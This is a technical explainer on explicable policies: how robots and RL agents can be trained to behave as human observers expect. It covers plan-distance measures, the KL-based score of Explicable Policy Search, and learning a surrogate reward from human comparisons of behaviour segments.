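# Learning explicable policies from human comparisons of behaviour segments

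## What an explicable policy is and why it can differ from the best one

An explicable policy is a rule for choosing actions that makes a robot or software agent behave as a human observer expects. The idea grew out of research on robots that work near people. Engineers normally build such robots to do their task as well as possible, but the resulting behaviour can baffle an observer who has a partial or mistaken idea of what the robot can do or of the conditions it is working in. Researchers therefore try to make the agent learn what its observer expects and act accordingly, even if it performs the task less well, as long as the loss is acceptable.

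Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, illustrate the problem with a drone. It has to fly from a starting point to a destination. On a good day it goes almost straight there, with a slight bend where the air nudges it. Now a heavy wind blows, and the person watching does not know about it. The straight path may no longer be possible. The drone can fly one long curve, or it can zigzag its way to the goal. The curve is more efficient because it has fewer sharp turns. The zigzag, Gong and Zhang suggest, will probably look more normal to the observer, because it resembles the straight flight she has in mind. (They offer this as a motivating picture and did not run it as an experiment.)

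### The terms, by way of the drone

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. At each moment the drone is in some *state* $s$, which includes its position, speed and remaining battery charge, and it takes an *action* $a$, such as a change of tilt. The *transition dynamics* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$. These probabilities depend on the wind, because the same tilt moves the drone differently in a gale than in still air. A *reward* function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each step. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the drone's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in every state. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of such a task, consists of the states, actions, dynamics and reward, together with a distribution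 of starting states $\rho$ and a discount factor $\gamma$.

One flight from start to finish leaves a *trajectory*, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ of states and actions. A *segment* is a short run cut out of a trajectory, perhaps the two seconds in which the drone makes a sharp turn. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting a little less:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

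The best policy, in the ordinary sense, is the one with the highest return on average over all the chance events along the way.

### Two models of one flight

That definition assumes a single set of dynamics and a single reward. Gong and Zhang use two Markov decision processes, which share their states, actions, starting distribution and discount factor. The agent's model contains the true dynamics $T_A$ and the engineered reward $r_A$, which the designer wrote. The human observer's model contains the dynamics she believes in, $T_A^H$, and her own reward function $r_H$, and she uses both to form her expectation of how the agent will act. The learning agent starts with only the engineered reward. It must learn about the true dynamics by acting, and about the observer's model from her feedback.

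The explicable policy can differ from the best one even when the observer and the designer agree completely on the goal and on what makes a good flight, because they may have different models of the dynamics. In an invented example, a drone's battery holds 200 units, the reward is minus 1 for every unit used and plus 200 for arriving, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

| Path | Return in the human's model (still air) | Return in the agent's model (heavy wind) |
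|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100 (uses 100 units) | −200 (battery runs out on the way) |
| Zigzag | 90 (uses 110 units) | 20 (uses 180 units) |
| Curve | 60 (uses 140 units) | 50 (uses 150 units) |

Both columns use the same reward function, but their rankings are exactly reversed. A drone with the best policy flies the curve. The observer sees it veer to one side when, as far as she can tell, a path 40 units better is open in front of it. The drone is working perfectly and her values match the designer's, but she doesn't know about the wind.

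The drone can't simply do what the observer expects either, because it would never arrive if it kept to the straight line. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) explain in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the human's model may call for plans that are impossible for the robot or far too inefficient, so the robot can use that model as a guide but can't always follow it. An explicable policy therefore has to take both the human's model and the robot's own into account. In the table, the zigzag's return is 30 points lower than the curve's, but its path is much closer to what the observer expected. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much weight the designer gives to explicability. The zigzag is also neither the agent's optimal path nor the one the observer expected, and Gong and Zhang stress that the search for explicable behaviour involves more than choosing one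 of those two or blending them.

The robot could instead keep its optimal plan and tell her about the wind. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati also describe this approach, in which the robot explains the facts that make its plan optimal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) is a recent example from reinforcement learning, with explanations that show a user what the environment would have had to be like for the agent to do what she expected. Gong and Zhang argue for adapting the behaviour because people and machines should communicate sparingly in some settings, such as teamwork, and because surprises are themselves a hazard in high-stakes ones. They also cite earlier work for the claim that unexpected behaviour reduces trust and team performance.

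### Four things explicability is easy to confuse with

The literature has many overlapping terms for behaviour that people can understand. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) proposed a taxonomy in which explicability measures how closely a plan matches the expectations of an observer who knows the goal. Its umbrella term is "interpretable behaviour", which is a little unfortunate because "interpretable" already had another meaning in machine learning.

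Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, warn about this clash. In machine learning, an **interpretable** model is one whose mechanism an expert can inspect, such as a tree of simple rules that researchers train to stand in for a neural network. Suppose an engineer fits such a tree to the drone's policy and finds the branch "in a strong crosswind, bear 30 degrees left". She can read the policy, but a bystander who has never seen the tree still sees the drone fly off in what looks like the wrong direction. A policy can also behave just as people expect while running on a network that nobody can read.

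**Legible** behaviour shows an observer which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing. If two landing pads sit side by side at the far end of a field, a straight flight to the left pad looks, for most of its length, like a flight to the right one, so a legible drone swings wide to the left early on. Someone who already knew the goal would find that swing odd. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents a method that deliberately departs from the motion an observer expects, but only up to a limit. In its studies with novice users, legibility rose within that limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people grew much less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

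There is some evidence that an agent can't make its goal legible by behaving inexplicably once the observer suspects that her list of possible goals is incomplete. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, showed online participants an office robot in a scene that included a plant and a bin. They named coffee and mail as possible goals but said the robot might have other tasks. One group saw a roundabout route that, under the rules of the grid, ruled out the mail. By the older definition of legibility, this should have pointed to coffee, yet 27 of 30 people concluded that the robot was after neither. Another group saw a route that fitted expectations, and 28 of 31 correctly said coffee. The samples were small and the scene was a toy one, but the difference between the groups was large.

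**Predictable** behaviour lets the observer foresee the rest of the plan from its beginning. Suppose a pylon stands in the middle of the drone's straight path, and the drone can pass it equally well on either side. The observer would be happy with either flight, so both are explicable, but she cannot predict which the drone will take until it starts to turn. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe behaviour that is predictable but inexplicable. A robot with an arm sticking out takes a long detour because the arm might hit a wall. The observer, who has not thought about the arm, finds the detour inexplicable, but once the robot has set off on it, she can predict exactly how it will continue. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, confirmed in experiments that legibility and predictability can also conflict.

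**Preferred** behaviour is what the person wants, and this boundary is the least clear of the four. The drone's owner may fully expect it to take the shortest line over the neighbour's garden and still wish that it wouldn't. Often, though, expectations and preferences are hard to tell apart. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that does not vacuum while people sleep. The residents may not want the noise, or they may not expect anyone to have designed a machine that cleans at odd hours. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that the difference might not matter to the algorithm, but it does matter in an experiment, because a person asked what she expects may report what she would like. They considered the early studies of explicable planning noticeably open to this error. It could also affect Gong and Zhang's method, in which an agent learns from people's answers about which of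 two segments is more expected.

Some researchers use these terms differently. Persiani and Hellström call an agent explicable when the observer correctly understands its intention. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses "explicable policies" for policies that signal a goal to a follower, which Chakraborti and colleagues would call legible.

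### From fixed plans to learned policies

The idea of explicable planning goes back to Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. Their opening example is a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan, and the people in the room, who don't know about its trouble, will not see it that way. (The example also shows how quickly expectation slides into preference. People object to broken bulbs whether or not they saw it coming.)

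Zhang and colleagues already had both the robot's own model and the human's model of the robot. They looked for the plan with the lowest sum of its cost and its weighted distance from the plan the human expects. The human knew the robot's goal because they had assigned it. The robot's model was written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The domains were deterministic, so each action had a fixed effect and a plan was a list of actions. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) continued the work with a simulated car and a physical delivery robot. In user studies on both, the computed explicable plans got higher explicability scores than the optimal plans.

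A drone in gusty wind doesn't fit a model in which each action has a fixed effect and there is a short list of states and actions. The same tilt can take the drone to different places, and its position and tilt vary continuously. Gong and Zhang (2022) extended explicable planning to reinforcement learning, with random dynamics and continuous states and actions. One policy can then produce many different flights, so they compare distributions of trajectories rather than a single plan with a single expected plan. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) keeps the two separate models and adds safety considerations, which earlier work had largely left out.

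### What the basic setting assumes

In Gong and Zhang's setting, the observer watches the drone but does not help it, get in its way, or plan her own work around it. Chakraborti and colleagues found the same restriction in all the work they surveyed. They considered it a gap because in most practical situations the human collaborates with the machine or at least adjusts to what it does. They point to earlier human-factors research in which legible motion was more desirable than predictable motion for people working with a robot, so results for a passive observer may not hold for a collaborator.

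The observer also knows the goal. Her reward function may differ from the designer's (perhaps she minds sharp turns more than he does), as long as the difference does not change what she thinks the goal is. She can see both the drone's states and its actions, and her false belief about the wind does not change while she watches.

Finally, her expectations are noisily rational. She most expects the trajectories that her own model rates highly, but doesn't rule out worse ones. Gong and Zhang concede that this assumption misses some human biases, and defend it as common practice. In a widespread form of the assumption, which Sreedharan and colleagues write in terms of cost, the probability she gives to a trajectory is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{return}}$, where $\beta$ sets how strictly she expects the best. With $\beta = 0.05$, the returns in the table's still-air column give probabilities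 of about 57% for the straight path, 35% for the zigzag and 8% for the curve. At $\beta = 0$, she finds all three equally likely. When $\beta$ is very large, she expects only the straight path. The zigzag and the curve then both have a probability of practically zero, so her expectations would not help a drone that cannot fly straight choose between them.

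## How explicability is measured

A designer who wants to give up some task return for explicability needs a numerical measure of explicability. Researchers first measured it for fixed plans by counting the steps that people could make sense of, or by calculating how far the plan was from an expected one. Explicable Policy Search (EPS), Gong and Zhang's method, compares two probability distributions instead.

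### Labels on the steps of a plan

Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand a plan by seeing which task each step serves. In their example, a rover on a small grid has to put a box into storage and observe two marked places. An observer who knows these goals watches one move at a time and labels each "collect", "store" or "observe". She can give a move several labels, or none if she can't see what it is for. The rover drives to a box and picks it up, and she labels both moves "collect". She now expects the rover to head for storage. It drives towards a marked place instead, but she can still label that move "observe". Then the rover goes straight back to where it was, and she gives that move no label.

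The score of a plan with $N$ actions is the share of actions that have at least one label:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[L(a_i) \neq \emptyset]$$

Here $L(a_i)$ is the set of labels on action $a_i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 0 if the set is empty and 1 otherwise. The rover's four moves score 0.75.

A robot comparing many plans can't ask someone to label them all, so Zhang and colleagues train a model to predict the labels. They use a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence together, so the label on one step can depend on the labels beside it. It takes the name of each action and the resulting state of the world, and predicts a label for each action. A major advantage is that nobody has to write down the human's model.

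Zhang and colleagues first tested the predictions in simulation, with a fixed rule in place of a person. The rule left blank any move that brought the rover no closer to finishing its known goals. To make the rover behave oddly, they gave it secret places to visit. After 1,000 training examples, the predicted score was generally between 50% and 150% of the true one. They regard this as effective, but the margin is wide. For a true score of 0.6, the prediction could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

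The researchers' human evidence comes from a physical robot that built towers of blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones, so the robot's least-effort plan could seem needlessly long. The researchers labelled training plans from 23 problems by hand and expanded them to about 15,000 examples by swapping the names of the blocks. Thirteen people then watched videos of two plans for each of eight new problems and labelled every action. The plans made with the learned labels scored 0.98 on average, and the least-effort plans scored 0.78. The same people also rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10, and the averages were 9.65 and 6.92 respectively.

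The ratings and the label scores agreed fairly well. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for the explicable plans and 0.67 for the optimal ones. This is decent support for the formula, at least in a simple task where the only label was "building tower". It is little evidence of the trained model's accuracy, because the label scores of 0.98 and 0.78 come from labels the viewers assigned.

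The main weakness of this formula is that a label records whether the observer can make sense of an action, not whether she expected it. The rover's unexpected turn towards the marked place counts as fully explicable. The robot that darkens a room by breaking the light bulbs would too, since anyone can see which task that serves. The formula also gives every action the same weight, so one bizarre act in a plan of 100 steps lowers the score by only 0.01. And someone has to choose the task labels for each new domain, which is hard when the robot is a drone that adjusts its tilt many times a second and has no obvious steps to label.

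### Distance from an expected plan

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, also use the share of explicable actions as the human score but predict it differently. They use the human's full model, which their method requires, to compute the plans that would be optimal if that model were correct, and treat these as the expected plans. They then measure three distances between the robot's plan and the closest expected plan.

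The *action distance* compares the set $A$ of different actions in the robot's plan with the set $A^*$ in the expected plan:

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A \cap A^*|}{|A \cup A^*|}$$

It is 0 if the plans use the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. The *causal-link distance* applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link consists of two consecutive actions and a fact that the earlier one makes true and the later one needs, as when a robot picks up a cup and then puts it on a tray. The *state-sequence distance* goes through the two plans side by side:

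$$\delta_S = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n'} d(s_k, s_k^*) + (n - n')\right]$$

The longer plan has $n$ steps and the shorter has $n'$. The term $d(s_k, s_k^*)$ uses the same kind of ratio to compare the facts that are true after step $k$ in each plan. Each extra step in the longer plan counts as a full difference of 1.

An example with the simulated car shows why one distance isn't enough. To change lanes, the car has to edge left three times, and people expect it to switch on its indicator first. If it edges left three times and then indicates, its plan contains the same actions as the expected one, so the action distance is 0, even though the late signal is what makes the plan inexplicable. If each state includes only the car's sideways position and whether the indicator is on, the two plans have no facts in common after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth, so the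 state-sequence distance is 3/4.

The last step is a regression that predicts a human score from the three distances. For the car, 20 licensed drivers judged 40 plans, producing 159 samples. A random forest, a regression method that averages many decision trees, explained 90.45% of the variation in their scores. For a delivery robot, with only 40 samples, it explained 75.29%. A linear method explained 53.66% for the car and 31.42% for the robot.

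These figures probably overstate how well the method predicts explicability. Kulkarni and colleagues report them as the fit after training and give no separate figure for unseen plans. A random forest can come close to memorising a small data set, and the 159 car samples contain at most 40 different sets of distances, because several drivers judged each plan. The user studies are more convincing because they used new problems, and for the car the explicable plan beat the optimal one in all 13. But the regression could achieve this by steering the search in the right direction, even if its predictions were quite inaccurate.

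The human's model is the bigger difficulty. For the car, Kulkarni and colleagues built it from a questionnaire given to 20 drivers. All of them agreed, for instance, that the car should signal before changing lanes, and 16 thought it should otherwise keep to the middle of its lane. The researchers followed the majority and left out two questions on which the drivers were divided. The resulting model represents a typical driver, so a particular passenger may disagree with it. For the delivery robot, an expert wrote the model.

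Even with a perfect model, choosing the expected plan is partly a guess. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their book that nobody knows which plan a person is comparing the robot's behaviour with, and that the nearest expected plan is only a stand-in.

### From distance to probability

Distance from the expected plan also leaves out the other things the robot could have done. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with two nearly identical maps. On both, participants expected a straight path and saw the robot take the same detour, but one map had more routes to the goal close to the straight path. Participants rated their surprise from 0 to 10. Among the 22 who had understood the task, the average was 8.227 on the map with more routes and 7.591 on the other ($p = 0.0401$). The effect and the sample are both small, but the difference is hard to explain if surprise depends only on distance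 from the expected plan.

The probability an observer assigns to a route depends on the alternatives she can think of, because the probabilities of all the routes must add up to 1. Suppose she considers the straight path four times as likely as the detour and can think of no other route. The detour then has a probability of 1/5. If she notices two more routes, each three times as likely as the detour, its probability falls to 1/11. The detour is as far from the straight path as before, but by taking it the robot has passed over more sensible alternatives.

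*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) shows that some older definitions of explicability are special cases of a probabilistic one. The observer has one or more models of the robot, plus a hypothesis that it is doing something she hasn't thought of, under which every behaviour is equally likely. A behaviour is explicable to the extent that she still believes in one of her own models after watching it. If she has just one model and her expectations are noisily rational, the score of a complete plan depends on the difference between its cost in her model and that of the lowest-cost plan. Planning researchers already used this difference as a distance. When $\beta$, the strictness of her expectations, is very large, the score reduces to the simplest definition, in which a plan is either expected or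 not.

### The KL score

The Bayesian score applies to one observed behaviour. Gong and Zhang score a whole policy, and for that they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. (The logarithms here are natural ones.)

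In EPS the outcomes are trajectories, written $\tau$. With the agent's policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi^H$ that the human expects, the two distributions are

$$p_A(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T_A(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$$p_A^H(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T_A^H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi^H(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Each product follows a trajectory from its starting state, multiplying the probability of every action by the probability of the state it leads to. The explicability score is $-D_{KL}(p_A \,\|\, p_A^H)$, so its highest possible value is 0. The starting distribution $\rho$ is the same in both and cancels out, which leaves

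$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\sum_t\left[\log\frac{T_A(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T_A^H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} + \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^H(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}$ means the average over the agent's own trajectories.

An agent can therefore lose points by choosing actions the human doesn't expect, or by taking actions that have effects she doesn't expect. Suppose she thinks that a forward tilt makes the drone drift sideways 5% of the time, but in the real wind it drifts 40% of the time. Each forward tilt then lowers the score by about 0.56, even if the drone's policy is exactly the one she has in mind. As Gong and Zhang point out, the agent has a reason to avoid places where the real dynamics differ from the ones she expects. If it can't avoid them, a perfect score may be impossible. The losses also add up over time, so scores from short and long tasks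 are not directly comparable.

A researcher needs to know how the human thinks the dynamics work and what policy the human expects to calculate the score, but cannot observe either directly. Gong and Zhang calculate it for simulated observers whose models they wrote themselves.

### Two routes

To illustrate the score, suppose a drone can reach its landing pad by a short route, A, or a detour, B. Under the engineered reward, A returns 10 and B returns 8. The observer thinks the short route is riskier than it is, so she expects A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The drone always flies a given route the same way, so each route counts as a single outcome.

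| Policy | Average return | Average probability under the human's model | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| Always B | 8 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| A 10% of the time, B 90% | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0 |

A drone that always takes A has a KL score of $-\log(1/0.1) = -2.303$, and one that always takes B has a KL score of $-\log(1/0.9) = -0.105$. A drone that copies the observer's probabilities gets 0, the highest possible score.

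The third column contains a simpler measure, which Gong and Zhang considered and rejected. It is the average probability, in the human's model, of the trajectories the agent produces, so a policy scores well if it produces trajectories the human expects. By this measure the best policy is always B. Gong and Zhang object that the average takes only the human's model into account, whereas explicability is a relation between two models. In their view, a trajectory should occur with the same probability in reality as in the human's model, and the score should fall if it occurs more or less often.

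The KL score is the average *logarithm* of the human's probability plus the entropy of the agent's trajectories, which measures how varied they are. The score is −0.105 + 0 = −0.105 for the drone that always takes B, and −0.325 + 0.325 = 0 for the drone that mixes its routes. The mixing drone does worse on expectedness and scores higher overall only because its routes are more varied.

### An observer who sees one run

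Someone who watches a single flight probably wouldn't agree that the mixing drone is the most explicable. Nine times out of ten she sees B, as she would from the drone that always does B, and the other time she sees A and is surprised.

The Bayesian score of Sreedharan and colleagues quantifies this. Suppose the observer starts out 90% confident in her model and gives 10% to the hypothesis that the drone is doing something she hasn't thought of, in which case A and B are equally likely. Her confidence in her model rises to 94% if she sees B and falls to 64% if she sees A. On average, it ends at 94% for the drone that always takes B, 91% for the mixing drone and 64% for the drone that always takes A. This score therefore ranks the drone that always takes B above the mixing drone, reversing their earlier order.

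The KL ranking makes more sense for someone who watches many flights. If she expects A one time in ten, 50 flights by route B should seem odd to her, because they have only about a 0.5% chance under her model. But "B with probability 0.9" can also mean that she is 90% sure the drone has a fixed habit of taking B. In that case, 50 flights by B would only confirm what she thought, and a drone that switched between routes would puzzle her. The noisily rational model is compatible with both readings. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest, for example, that a low $\beta$ could represent an observer who can't properly tell apart strategies of similar cost. An agent that matched her probabilities would then behave randomly because she was uncertain.

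This has little effect in the two-route example, where always taking B scores −0.105. It matters more when the observer finds several behaviours acceptable. If a pylon stands in the drone's way and she considers left and right equally likely, a drone that always passes on the left scores −0.693, although no one watching would find that strange. With ten equally likely routes, always taking the same one scores −2.303. Always taking A in the two-route example gets the same score, even though the observer thought B nine times as likely. A low KL score can therefore mean either that the agent does surprising things or that it is more consistent than she expected.

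### The direction of the divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ and $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ usually differ. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2022) studies the two directions as separate ways to improve a policy. EPS puts the agent's distribution first, and this order affects which mistakes are penalized heavily.

There could also be a third route, C, which the observer believes is impossible. One drone might always take B, while another follows her expected mixture of A and B on 99% of its flights and takes C on the other 1%.

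| Behaviour | Divergence as in EPS | Divergence reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Always B, never A | 0.105 | infinite |
| Expected mixture 99% of the time, C 1% | infinite | 0.010 |

In EPS, the divergence is an average over the trajectories the agent takes. A trajectory it never takes adds nothing to that average, however much the human expected it. Leaving one out raises the divergence only because the agent then takes other trajectories more often than she expected. If the agent leaves out trajectories to which she gave a total probability of $m$, and otherwise keeps her proportions, the divergence is $-\log(1-m)$, which is 0.69 when $m = 0.5$. But the divergence is infinite if the agent takes, however rarely, a trajectory to which she gave zero probability.

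Averaging over the agent's own trajectories is reasonable because an observer reacts to what she sees and may never notice that some other route has gone unused. The measure still penalises a car that fails to signal, because she considers trajectories without the signal unlikely. The choice is also convenient because task return is averaged the same way, so Gong and Zhang can combine explicability and task return in one objective.

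The penalty for unexpected behaviour has no upper limit, but it grows slowly as the observer's probability for that behaviour falls. If she gives C a chance of one in a million, a drone that takes it on 1% of its flights loses only 0.08. If she gives it one in a trillion, the loss is 0.22. A noisily rational observer never gives a possible trajectory zero probability, so in practice an agent can do something she finds almost unthinkable once in a hundred runs and still score well. A designer who cares about rare but extreme surprises would need another way to guard against them.

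### Trajectories that look alike

Plan distances capture how similar two behaviours look, which has no direct effect on the KL score. Suppose one drone always flies a path one metre to the side of B, and another always flies a series of loops. If the human's model gives each of these behaviours a probability of 0.001, both drones score −6.91. A distance measure would put the first very close to the expected route and the second far from it.

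The human's model often makes up for part of this. If she allows for some wobble in the drone's flight, she will give a path close to B a probability close to B's, and the loops a much lower one. Her probabilities then reflect how similar each path is to B, unless her model is too strict or the researcher's estimate of it is too crude.

Gong and Zhang's own example of the drone in the wind depends on similarity, since the zigzag is supposed to look normal because of its shape. In the battery example, where her probabilities were about 35% for the zigzag and 8% for the curve, a drone that always zigzags gets a better KL score than one that always takes the curve (−1.05 against −2.55), but this is because the zigzag uses less battery in her model, not because of its shape. If the curve had used less battery than the zigzag in still air, the curve would have scored better, however odd it looked.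 Gong and Zhang describe similarity and distribution matching as separate and equally important aspects of explicability, and leave a score that combines them to future work.

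## Learning a reward for expected behaviour from segment comparisons

The observer can't write down the probabilities that the KL score requires, because few people could say whether they gave a drone's zigzag a probability of 0.03 or 0.003. But most people can say which of two short clips looks more like what they expected. Gong and Zhang use these comparisons to fit a *surrogate reward*, $u_H$, which assigns each step of behaviour a number that is high when the observer expects that behaviour.

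In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using raters who watched pairs of clips and chose the one they preferred. Gong and Zhang use most of the same method but ask raters about expected behaviour instead of preference.

### From one answer to a reward

For example, an observer might watch two segments of the same length from the drone's recorded flights. The drone flies nearly straight in one and makes a wide turn in the other. The observer then says which is more expected.

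The surrogate reward is a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number for that step. The program adds up the numbers over each segment and converts the two sums into a predicted answer:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t u_H(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t u_H(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t u_H(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns scores into the chances of winning a paired comparison. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the rewards sum to −2 for the straight segment and −3 for the turn, the model predicts that the observer will pick the straight one with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$.

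Her actual answer then corrects the network through the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$-\mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if she picked the first segment and 0 if she picked the second. The loss is 0.313 if she picks the straight segment and 1.313 if she picks the turn. Training reduces the loss by raising $u_H$ on every step of the segment she picked and lowering it on every step of the other. The correction is proportional to the probability that the network gave to the segment she did not pick. That probability is 0.731 if she picks the turn and 0.269 if she picks the straight segment, so picking the turn changes $u_H$ almost three times as much.

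Christiano and colleagues also let raters declare a tie, which sets both values of $\mu$ to one half, or say that they couldn't compare the clips, in which case the program discarded the pair. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. When the segments' sums differ by 10, this assumption reduces the loss from one mistaken answer from 10 to about 3. Gong and Zhang's formula doesn't include this assumption.

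Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and raters needed only three to five seconds to compare each pair. With 700 answers, their simulated robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The same number of comparisons between single frames worked much less well. Longer clips gave the network more information per clip but less per frame, so the team chose the shortest length at which raters no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening.

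### Choosing the pairs and keeping the data current

An observer will answer only so many questions, so it matters which pairs she sees. Christiano and colleagues train three networks on different random samples of the answers collected so far. The program then draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the networks' predictions differ most. If the networks put the chance that she picks the straight segment at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, her answer will be evidence against at least one of these predictions. If all three put it at 0.5, she may find the segments equally expected, and her answer would improve the networks little.

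Gong and Zhang also select pairs by uncertainty, but the benefit is doubtful. Christiano and colleagues call their uncertainty measure crude and found that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. It is also unclear whether Gong and Zhang ever used this selection method with real people. Their main text describes active selection for the driving study, but in the appendix they report selecting the pairs manually.

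The comparisons have to continue while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally forever. Its reward had been learned only from the early agent's behaviour. The EPS algorithm therefore repeats a loop in which the agent acts, the observer compares segments, the program refits $u_H$, and the agent updates its policy.

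Each refit of the reward network makes the stored rewards out of date. This matters because Gong and Zhang train the policy with soft actor-critic, which learns partly by replaying old steps. For example, a sharp turn from an early flight might still have a surrogate reward of −0.5 when the latest network would give it −2. They therefore recompute the surrogate rewards of all stored steps after each refit, but leave the observer's answers unchanged.

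### What changes when the question is about expectation

In Christiano and colleagues' work, the learned reward defined the whole task because the agent had no other reward. In EPS, the designer's engineered reward still defines the task, and $u_H$ represents the observer's expectations. This narrower role for the learned reward is probably necessary. Gong and Zhang plotted the learned $u_H$ and found so much uncertainty that they consider it a poor guide to a policy by itself, though useful as an addition to the engineered reward.

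A user's false belief also has a different effect when she is asked what she expects rather than what she prefers. Gong's doctoral thesis, *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (2022), describes a waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. A user who thinks rain will damage the robot prefers to see it take covered walkways. An agent that treats her answers as statements of what is valuable may learn that covered walkways are good in themselves, and use them on sunny days too. If she is asked what she expects instead, her false belief doesn't spoil the answer, because she really does expect the robot to stay under cover in the rain.

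In preference learning, only the differences between rewards affect the predicted answers, but Gong and Zhang also want the sums of $u_H$ to be logarithms of the observer's probabilities. This requires her to choose segments in proportion to how probable she finds them. If she thinks route B is nine times as likely as route A, she must name B in nine answers out of ten. A real person might well name B every time, because she was asked which route she expects more. The loss would then keep falling as the two sums moved further apart, and only a limit such as clipping would stop them. The fitted function would still rank the routes correctly but would badly overstate her confidence. Gong and Zhang list this choice model among the assumptions that future work should relax.

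### Why one function can replace two unknowns

The two unknowns in the KL score are the observer's dynamics $T_A^H$ and her expected policy $\pi^H$, and the score uses only the sum of their logarithms at each step. Gong and Zhang therefore define

$$u_H = \log T_A^H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi^H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the observer expects a forward tilt with probability 0.8 and thinks it will keep the drone on course 95% of the time. A forward tilt that keeps the drone on course then has a value of $\log 0.8 + \log 0.95 = -0.27$. The agent can calculate the score without knowing how much of the −0.27 comes from each part.

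Their Proposition 1 states that there is exactly one function $u_H$ for which

$$p_A^H(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_t u_H(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

gives the observer's distribution of expected trajectories. The sign $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant factor". That at least one function works seems clear from the definition, because exponentiating a sum of logarithms gives back the product of probabilities. (The formula leaves out the probability of the starting state, which is harmless if every run starts in the same place.)

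The argument that no other function works starts from the constant factor, which allows the sum over a whole trajectory to differ from the true sum of logarithms by some number $C_1$. Since a trajectory can have any length, including a single step, each step's value must also equal its true value plus $C_1$. The sum over $n$ steps then differs from the true sum by $nC_1$. But it can differ by only $C_1$, so $C_1$ must be 0 when $n$ is greater than 1.

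### A constant that equal segments cannot reveal

The last step of that argument relies on runs of different lengths. Adding 1 to $u_H$ at every step makes the effect easy to see.

| Lengths of the two segments | Sums before | Chance of picking the first | Sums after adding 1 per step | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | −2 and −3 | 0.731 | 0 and −1 | 0.731 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 and −3 | 0.731 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |

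When the two clips have equal lengths, both sums rise by the same amount and the prediction stays the same. The observer's answers therefore can't distinguish the original function from the shifted one, no matter how many the observer gives. Since the clips in the standard method all have the same length, Proposition 1 doesn't guarantee that the method will find the one correct function.

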